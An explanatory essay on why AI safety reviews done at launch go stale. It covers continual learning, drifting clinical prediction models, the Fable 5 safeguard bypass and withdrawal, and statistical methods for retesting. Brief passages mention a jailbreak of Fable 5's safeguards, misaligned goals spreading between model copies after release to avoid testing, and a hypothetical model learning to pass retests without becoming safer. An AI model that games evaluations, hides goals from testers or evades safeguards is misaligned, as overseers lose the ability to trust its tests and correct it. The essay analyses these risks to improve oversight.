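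If a launch review shows that a model can do something dangerous, the finding holds as long as people have access to those weights and can use them in the same way. But if the review concludes that the model can't do it, the conclusion covers only the techniques the testers tried. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin below its threshold, but it has to guess how wide to make it, because it is allowing for techniques nobody has invented yet.

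### When outputs come back as inputs

A system's answers can affect what people send it next. When the retailer's assistant pays out in response to a wording from the forum, more people try that wording, so the requests that the assistant handles worst become a larger share of the total.

Something like this may have contributed to Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, which xAI blamed on instructions that led the chatbot to mirror other people's posts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the episode in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* as a case of character traits spreading during a deployment. The two accounts are compatible, because a chatbot that mirrors posts would find more of the same material to mirror as people reposted and discussed its messages. It's unclear how much each factor contributed.

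Redwood Research worries more broadly that bad goals could spread between copies of a model while they are in use. It suggests that this could happen in less capable models than deliberate deception would require, because a model whose bad goals arise only after release doesn't have to hide them during testing. For now this is a hypothesis, and one chatbot's odd behavior is weak evidence for it.

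The people who check a system's work can also change. Finlayson and colleagues report that radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms became worse at detecting disease themselves. A launch review that was based on people catching the system's mistakes may be out of date a year later because those people have become less careful.

### Memory and learning during use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) is about models that change their own weights as people use them, which researchers call continual learning. The argument goes as follows:

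1. Developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The evaluation is informative because testers and users have the same model.
2. A model that learns during use has different weights after six months from the ones that testers saw.
3. The behaviour that developers instil through safety training depends on those same weights, and nothing protects it from being overwritten.
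4. After enough learning, the evaluation describes a model that no longer exists.

The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After launch, it gets better at exploiting software flaws by learning from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns from users who object to its refusals, and because most of them are honest, it refuses less often. These changes happen without anyone attacking it. Constant retesting is only a partial answer, because the model would learn from the tests too, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

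The essay proposes limiting how far a model may drift before someone retests it, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour, and checking inside the network that the mechanisms behind refusals are still there. It acknowledges that none of these methods is fully developed.

The argument seems right for the systems it describes, but few if any leading products of 2026 work that way. The essay says that continual learning at scale hasn't arrived for frontier models. It also excludes memory features and document retrieval, because they don't change the weights and a person can delete a harmful document.

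In a position paper on evaluating systems that learn, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use a broader definition that includes memory features and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. They note that both are already in wide use, while changing the weights after deployment is still a research topic.

For a finding about a whole system, the wider boundary makes more sense. A test on a new account shows how an assistant treats a new user, but it may reveal little about how the assistant behaves in an account with a year of saved notes, including one that the user works in security and another that a manager once approved an exception for him. CodeBot's gradual loss of refusals could happen in that single account without any change to the weights. The damage is easier to contain, since someone can read and delete the notes, and a new account starts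 without them. Memory shared by many agents would be more worrying. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that goals and values could spread from one copy of a model to another through a shared memory bank.

A frozen model's weights stay the same between updates, but new users, attacks and techniques can make a finding about the model out of date. The Oxford essay therefore goes too far in saying that an evaluation of such a model remains valid until the next update.

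### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have a longer record of checking models in use, and one of the best-known cases involves a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

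In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. When it raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis or developing it during the stay.

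The researchers attributed the model's apparent decline after launch to differences in how its accuracy was measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to doctors, who need the warning before they recognise the illness, though he didn't think it had miscalculated.

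University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

If Singh is right, the original test was unrepresentative from the start, and repeating it every year would have produced the same reassuring number. The remedy was a different test, run by people with no stake in the old one. A real change in the patients between 2013–2015 and 2018–2019 may also have contributed, and a single study at one hospital can't separate the two causes.

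The same model did go through a real shift soon afterwards, when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

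Wong and colleagues say that the higher share could come from the mix of patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. This would be a change in P(*x*). Finlayson and colleagues say that the pandemic also altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever was now more likely to have another cause. This is a change in P(*y*|*x*). How much each change mattered can't be determined from the alert counts, because the study did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

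Epic replaced the model with version 2, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates to November 2022. The paper describes two changes that address the earlier criticism. Each hospital trains the model on its own past patients, and the model learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

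| Who tested it | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan researchers, published 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, published 2026 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | 2 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Four health systems, published 2026 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the outside results roughly agreed with the company's own, but they still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that used another's alarm setting could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

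### Four hospital systems that nobody updated

To tell real change from a bad launch test, someone has to measure the same system more than once while it's in use. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) did this for four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation, following each for 18 to 24 months. The models, their input definitions and their alarm thresholds stayed the same throughout.

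Besides AUC, Kopanitsa measured calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

| System | AUC: before launch → first 6 months → later | Calibration slope over the same periods |
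|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis support | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

An unrepresentative launch test could explain the drop from the first column of figures to the second. The second and third columns both come from live use, so the drop between them means something changed after release. In systems A and B, calibration worsened well before AUC did. A hospital that tracked only AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong in the first six months, even though the risk scores staff were acting on had already become unreliable.

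The loss of calibration was only weakly related to changes in the patients, such as their age and sex mix, and much more strongly related to missing and late data. In A and B, the patients stayed much the same, but vital signs and laboratory results increasingly failed to reach the model by the time it made its prediction. These are associations from a study of four anonymous systems in one organisation, so they can't prove that missing data caused the decline.

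A model's warnings can also distort measurements of its accuracy. Kopanitsa notes that a warning can lead doctors to treat a patient early, which prevents the predicted emergency and makes a useful alert look false. Conversely, Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert could help make its own prediction look correct, because it may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, and the study identified sepsis partly by those orders. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after version 2 arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely in their data.

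Not every model degrades, and those that do degrade at different rates. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will degrade. Over Kopanitsa's observation period, AUC fell by 0.02 for system C and 0.07 for system D, so a retest date that suited system C could have been much too late for system D.

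## What is the case for relying on the launch review?

Even when a launch review has gone out of date, a second review may not be worth doing, because reviewers who spend a week rechecking last year's model can't spend that week on the one about to come out. Governments, developers and commentators have given several reasons for doing most of the review work before launch, though nobody in the cases below argues that a system should have no review afterward.

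### Harms that nobody can undo

If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing the model the next day doesn't undo the help. The safeguards have to work from the first day, so someone has to test them before launch.

The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't delete those copies, add a filter to them, or stop people from fine-tuning away the model's refusals.

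A rough calculation shows what each kind of review contributes. Suppose a weakness leads to *r* serious incidents a day on average. The developer takes *d* days to notice it and *w* days to repair or withdraw the system. Then

expected incidents = *r* × (*d* + *w*)

A launch review lowers the incident rate, *r*, because it finds weaknesses before anyone can use them, while a later review shortens *d*, the time the developer takes to notice one. Suppose a weakness causes one incident every 100 days and takes a day to repair. If the developer notices it after 180 days, the expected number of incidents is about 1.8, compared with about 0.08 if the developer notices after a week. With published weights, the repair time, *w*, has no upper limit because old copies stay in use, so safety depends almost entirely on lowering *r* before release. The same is true when a single incident would be a catastrophe,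 since even 0.08 expected incidents is then far too many.

This is a strong argument for a strict launch review, and for an even stricter one before a developer publishes weights. Later reviews are still useful. A flaw found in published weights a year later is a reason to warn the companies running them, and for the developer not to publish a more capable successor with the same flaw. With a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's or its partners' servers, the developer can also switch off access.

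### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company who says the government had also approved the release.

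Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Willison, who had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

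Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

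The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the same weights and a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

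It's unclear whether the government would have lifted the controls without the filter, which Anthropic built in close cooperation with officials. But *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports more general commitments from Lutnick's second letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026), Lutnick links the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

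Fable 5 returned as a different system because its new filter flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on Mercor's software-engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a separate benchmark of professional work by agents, the score barely changed (43.6% before, 43.3% after). A customer who had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have needed to repeat some of those tests but not others.

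A developer can evidently switch off a hosted model within hours. But this withdrawal cut off every user for almost three weeks to exclude a group that the company couldn't identify. It was also made easier by the model being only three days old, since few customers can have rebuilt their work around it, and by Anthropic's other models staying available. Withdrawing a system after a year of use would probably be much harder.

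Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could launch anything. It has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to propose a scale for rating a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

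Switching off a model also doesn't take back what people have already copied from it. This may have happened with Claude Fable 5. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5 (training on its answers). According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, experts raised doubts about the claim. If Kratsios is right, some of Fable 5's abilities now exist in weights that Anthropic can't withdraw.

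### Leverage before customers depend on the product

Stopping a developer should be easier before launch, when no customers would lose the product. The US government's treatment of OpenAI in the same month fits this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and at their request began with a small group of trusted partners. The government limited that launch with a request, but to stop Fable 5 it used a power that, according to an export-control expert, the Commerce Department had never used before. Other experts doubted that export rules cover models that people access over the internet.

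The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and may have agreed more readily as a result. Still, developers have a strong financial reason to cooperate before launch. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staff member, points out that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. (The essay opens with a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's views.) The same pressure also gives developers a reason to push for quick approval.

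Leverage is also of little use if the reviewer doesn't yet know what to object to. If Reuters' source is right, the government approved Fable 5 and changed its mind within three days. A regulator can keep some leverage after launch by making its approval conditional, as Lutnick did when he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Someone then has to keep checking whether either has happened.

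### Scarce reviewers and routine paperwork

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards against cyber misuse, but it couldn't do that for every update. Staff may be even scarcer in government. The *Hyperdimensional* essay says that officials fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that the rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

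Repeated reviews can also become a formality. Suppose the appliance retailer reruns its 3,000 conversations every January and the assistant passes every time. By the third year, nobody reads the transcripts, and none of the conversations tests the assistant's new ability to issue refunds. Managers might then be more confident than if they had run no test. It is unclear how often this happens. A developer that launches a model every few weeks runs the same risk with its launch reviews.

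The scarcity of experts is a good reason not to repeat the whole launch review, but part of it can still be repeated, since a program can rerun automated tests while the experts look at what has changed. Release also brings in outside reviewers, such as Amazon's researchers. Anthropic has set up a programme for outside security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Small updates and the GPT-4.1 dispute

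Many updates are small, and a full review of each would delay fixes. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that responses falling short of the company's standards dropped by 65–80%. If OpenAI had held back the update until then, people in distress would have had the worse version for another 24 days. But OpenAI may well have finished its tests before the update, in which case testing wouldn't have delayed the fix.

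OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 shows how hard it can be to decide which releases count as small. OpenAI promoted the model as substantially better than GPT-4o at some kinds of coding, but published no system card for it. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson, asked why, pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, which concentrates on releases with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't already address. In Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, says that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3.

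These are reasonable grounds for skipping most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did publish a card for o3, a reasoning model it announced the same week, and judged that model to be below the "High" threshold in all three categories the framework tracks. A less intelligent model is probably below the threshold too. However, the timing is awkward, because Fortune (2025) dates the revised framework to 15 April, a day after the date in GPT-4.1's identifier.

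The inference from o3 also doesn't extend to how well GPT-4.1 follows a customer's safety instructions. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. With instructions written for GPT-4o, the chatbot was three times as likely to go off topic and allow misuse when it ran on GPT-4.1. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions didn't help. Rewriting them from scratch did, but took four to five hours. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its result describes one system rather than GPT-4.1 in general. Still, a business needs this kind of result before it upgrades, and a review limited to catastrophic risks wouldn't produce it.

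Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* that the GPT-4.1 release probably added very little risk, but he objected that outsiders had to assume this. OpenAI hadn't written even one sentence saying that it had run its usual tests and found no problem, and he thought this set a bad precedent. He also noted that a faster and cheaper model can make a harmful use worthwhile when it wasn't before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but wanted the company to be open about having dropped an earlier commitment to test them.

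The critics have the stronger argument about publication. GPT-4.1 looked like a minor step at launch, but OpenAI doesn't plan to shut it down until January 2027, about 21 months after its release. Facchini found that the biases of the answers returned under its name changed while it was in use.

The risk from small updates also adds up. If each of 12 updates independently has a 2% chance of invalidating a finding of the launch review, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

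OpenAI now reports on many of its updates. When it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub. According to McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, the company planned to update the hub alongside major releases. OpenAI's text, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, describes system cards as a record of safety at launch and the hub as ongoing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covered new versions of models that were only weeks old and distinguished them from the July versions still running in its coding product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further updates and addenda for October. A short report for each notable update is therefore practical, at least for a large company.

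### Monitoring as a cheaper substitute

Monitoring covers real use, so it can catch failures that no tester imagined, and it doesn't require a team of experts to repeat a review every few months. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually, so it combined its filters with monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly stopped testing for persuasion risk before release under its framework, and said it would address political influence campaigns through detection and stricter licence terms.

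This argument favours one kind of later review over another. Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic had to keep customers' data for 30 days, which it says they disliked. A developer can't monitor published weights on other people's machines, and a monitor detects only what its designers set it to detect. Anthropic's usual checks missed the server faults of August 2025 for weeks, and Amazon's researchers, rather than a monitor, revealed the Fable 5 bypass.

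### Learning from early release

Some people see the limits of testing as a reason to release a model and learn from its use. Hyperdimensional argues that nobody can work out technical safety by thought alone, just as nobody could have designed the field of cybersecurity when software was new. On this view, wide use of Fable 5 would have shown Anthropic which of its filters blocked too much, and the company could have loosened them without losing safety. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* says one reason for releasing that model as a research preview was to see people use it in ways the company might not have expected.

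The Fable 5 episode partly supports this. Outside researchers found a gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic closed most of it in about two weeks. But Anthropic described the gap as minor. Learning from release works well when failures are frequent, visible and easy to repair, as with a filter that blocks harmless requests, but badly when the first failure could kill people. The *Hyperdimensional* essay itself accepts that caution in a public release is probably wise.

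Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, also recommends "early release and iteration", but of risk-management practices. He isn't proposing that companies release untested models. His argument goes as follows:

1. Risk assessment in a mature industry such as nuclear power deals with a limited set of known failures. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and there are no past cases of the worst ones to count.
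2. Reaching the same maturity in AI could take decades. For some risks, good evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do.
3. Halting AI development for that long is unrealistic, and leaving it without any risk management is unappealing.
4. Companies should therefore adopt rough practices now and revise them often.

His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company names a capability it will test for and the protections it will need if the model has it. He suggests judging these commitments less on their rigour than on how often the company revises them and whether it resolves the open questions. This supports doing an imperfect launch review today, and also reviewing older models again, because a model that passed under last year's method might fail under this year's.

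### Use inside the company

Another objection is that a review at launch comes too late, because developers use their models internally first. Anthropic's staff, for example, were working with Mythos 5.1 before its launch review was complete. An agent with access to a company's code could sabotage that code, and a thief could steal the model's weights, even if no customer ever uses the product.

The US executive order of June 2026 doesn't solve this. Its voluntary framework lets developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, so the timing depends on outside release. Laws on internal use also have gaps. The objection is a reason to add a review before a model's first serious use inside the company, but the launch review is still needed because employees don't use a model the way millions of strangers will.

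### When one review would be enough

Irreversible harm and leverage are reasons for a strong launch review, and neither counts against a later one. The arguments from small updates and monitoring are about which later reviews to run and how large to make them. Only the argument from scarce reviewers could justify having no later reviews, and only if they would find nothing that anyone could act on. That is plausible for a system with fixed weights, instructions and tools, a stable group of users, and mistakes that staff notice quickly and can correct easily. The retailer's assistant fit this description fairly well in January but no longer did by December.

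## When should a review be repeated, and how much of it?

By December, the appliance retailer needs to review its assistant again. It could have done this on a fixed date, after each change, or a little every day, and each approach would have found different problems.

| Form | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Slow changes and unannounced ones, at the next date | Anything that starts after one review, until the next | Staff time on every date, even if nothing has changed |
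| Triggered review | Changes that someone notices, such as a new model or tool | Silent changes, and gradual shifts in what people ask | Good records, and work at short notice |
| Continuous monitoring | Failures in real use that its measurements cover | Failures that nobody defined, and the first case of a rare disaster | Setting up the measurements, storing customers' data, chasing false alarms |

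Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare much the same options for auditors who work for a developer but report to its board. They treat a yearly audit of high-risk areas as the professional norm. Quarterly audits are rare even in other high-risk industries, because each one requires weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, and takes people away from safety work.

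Findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to expire fastest and findings about who can stop a release to expire slowest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends matching the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. The retailer might check every week whether the assistant still refuses refunds that the policy excludes, and once a year who has permission to edit its instructions. Nobody has established the right intervals, and the US standards agency NIST treats the question as open.

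### What a calendar leaves uncovered

A simple model gives a rough idea of what an interval buys. Call a change material if it is big enough to put a finding in doubt. Suppose material changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and reviews come every *T* years. The chance that no change has arrived by time *t* after a review is e^(−*rt*). The average of this over the interval from 0 to *T* is (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*), which is the share of time when the last review is still up to date. So

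share of time with an unreviewed change = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*)

| Material changes a year | Annual review | Quarterly review | Monthly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 75% | 37% | 15% |
| 12 | 92% | 68% | 37% |

Four changes a year is a modest assumption. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, or 3.3 a year, and customers also make changes of their own. With four changes a year, the retailer would have to review its assistant about every 20 days to get the share below 10%.

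The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a review takes no time, and that it finds everything. If changes come in clusters, the review stays up to date for longer with the same number of changes per year. If they come at regular intervals, the timing of the review matters a lot. With a release exactly every three months, an annual review done the day after a release is out of date for about 75% of the year, and one done the day before is out of date for nearly all of it. The formula doesn't cover a gradual shift in what customers ask, because such a shift has no date. The percentages describe how long the retailer relies on an old review, not how long it runs an unsafe system, since an unreviewed change may be harmless.

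Some material changes happen outside the system. Gomez and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers using its model were still closely directing the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A developer that planned its year's audits in August would have been relying on an outdated view of the threat by November.

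A triggered review avoids the wait for the next scheduled date, but it still takes time. If the system changes *r* times a year on average, and each change starts a review that lasts *D* years while the system keeps running, then the share of time with an unreviewed change is 1 − e^(−*rD*). With four changes a year and a two-week review, this is 14%. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. At seven weeks the share is 42%, which is worse than the 37% for quarterly review. The quarterly figure assumes instant reviews, however, so the comparison favors quarterly review. A rapid audit also examines a company's controls, and rerunning automated tests should be much faster. If the customer can stay on the old version until the review is finished, the share falls to zero.

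Triggers also miss changes, which is a good reason to keep a calendar even when they seem to work. If the retailer hears about three of the four changes, and each triggered review covers only the change that prompted it, the fourth waits for the next scheduled review. The *r* = 1 row of the table then applies, and the retailer has an unnoticed change running 37% of the time with an annual review and 12% with a quarterly one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether a system may stay in use, combines triggers with a calendar by giving each piece of evidence a review date and a list of the components it depends on. Someone re-examines the evidence when the date arrives or a component changes, whichever comes first.

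### Noticing that something has changed

The trigger that takes the least work is a change in the system's recorded configuration. Software can turn the model identifier, instructions, filters and tool permissions into a digest, a short code that changes whenever any of them does. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes counting any change in the digest as a modification under the EU's AI Act. Applied literally, this rule would count even a corrected typo in the instructions, so someone would still have to decide which changes are material. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the field has not yet agreed on how to decide this.

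A digest covers only what the retailer can see, and Facchini's proposal to repeat audits when a model changes depends on developers giving notice. The retailer therefore has to look at the outputs to notice a change the developer doesn't announce.

One way to repeat a review is to run a regression test, in which staff send the system the same set of requests after every update and compare the results with the old ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) current as the system changes. The method includes regression tests with thresholds that raise an alert.

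The comparison should go request by request, because an average can hide changes in individual answers, as it did with GPT-4 on the medical exam. Reynolds writes δᵢ for the change in the score on item *i* and separates two quantities:

net change = (1/*N*) Σ δᵢ  instability = (1/*N*) Σ |δᵢ|

If half the answers get better and half get worse by the same amount, the changes cancel out and the net change is zero, even though the instability is above zero. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median absolute net change was under one percentage point, but the median instability was nearly seven. The researchers changed the questions and kept the models the same, so these figures don't show what a typical update does.

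Some instability is random, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The retailer should therefore run its test twice at launch to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. It should also replace some of the requests from time to time, because staff who keep adjusting the instructions until the old tests pass will eventually tune the system to those tests. The comparison detects only changes, so it will miss a request that the assistant gets equally wrong in January and December.

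A more general method is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in a 2024 paper of that name. It works as follows:

1. Collect several answers to each of a set of prompts from a reference, such as the original model.
2. Later, collect answers to the same prompts from the live service.
3. Calculate how different the two batches of text are.
4. Mix the answers together, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
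5. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, conclude that the two sources are different.

A test of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Later methods compare the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word, which takes far fewer requests. These tests don't require anyone to define a failure, so they can detect changes that no one anticipated. For the same reason, a positive result shows only that the outputs are different, and they might be safer or just longer. With a closed model, the reference has to be a batch of answers that the customer saved earlier, so the retailer would have needed to save some in January.

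### How many tests it takes

To find out whether a change has made the system less safe, the retailer has to compare failure rates. The usual approximation for the number of tests needed on each side of the change is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the failure rate before the change and *p*₂ the rate after it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%, *n* is about 2,300, so the retailer needs 2,300 tests before the change and another 2,300 after it. If a person takes two minutes to mark each conversation, each set takes about 77 hours.

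The number of tests needed depends heavily on the size of the change. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% takes only about 280 tests on each side, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Most companies therefore cannot detect a small rise in a rare failure with hand-marked tests.

The retailer's assistant had no failures in 3,000 conversations in January. If staff rerun all 3,000 in December, the difference between the two runs will be significant at the 5% level only if there are at least six failures. But even one reply that reveals another customer's address is worth investigating, whether or not it proves that the assistant has changed.

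Live conversations are much more plentiful than fixed test requests, and a program can mark them cheaply. But live failures can also rise because users' requests have changed, as when Christmas shoppers ask harder questions. A fixed test uses the same requests each time, so a rise in failures there suggests that the system is the cause. If live failures rise while the fixed test results stay flat, the change in requests is the more likely cause. Running both helps reviewers distinguish between the two.

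### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it on an unchanged system. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

and the expected number is 2.6 a year. (If every week's results go against the same January baseline, the tests aren't independent, and the 93% is somewhat too high.) Staff who have investigated two or three false alarms may not take the next one seriously. The retailer could use a much stricter level for each test, about 0.1%, which would hold the yearly chance to 5%. It would then need about 5,100 tests on each side to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

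Sequential tests are designed for people who want to keep looking. In one simple version, the retailer already has a good estimate that the assistant fails 1% of the time, and wants to know if the rate has reached 2%. It keeps a score, which starts at 1:

- Each failure doubles the score, because a failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%.
- Each pass multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, because a pass is slightly less likely at 2%.
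- If the score reaches 20, the retailer raises an alarm.

If the true rate is still 1%, the expected score after the next test equals the current score (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1). A score that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds however long the test runs and however often anyone looks, so checking every day doesn't raise it.

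If the failure rate rises to 2%, the alarm comes after roughly 800 tests on average. An ordinary one-off test would need about as many if the 1% rate were already known, so the retailer saves few tests when the change is small. Large changes are detected much sooner, with a jump to 10% setting off the alarm after about 55 tests.

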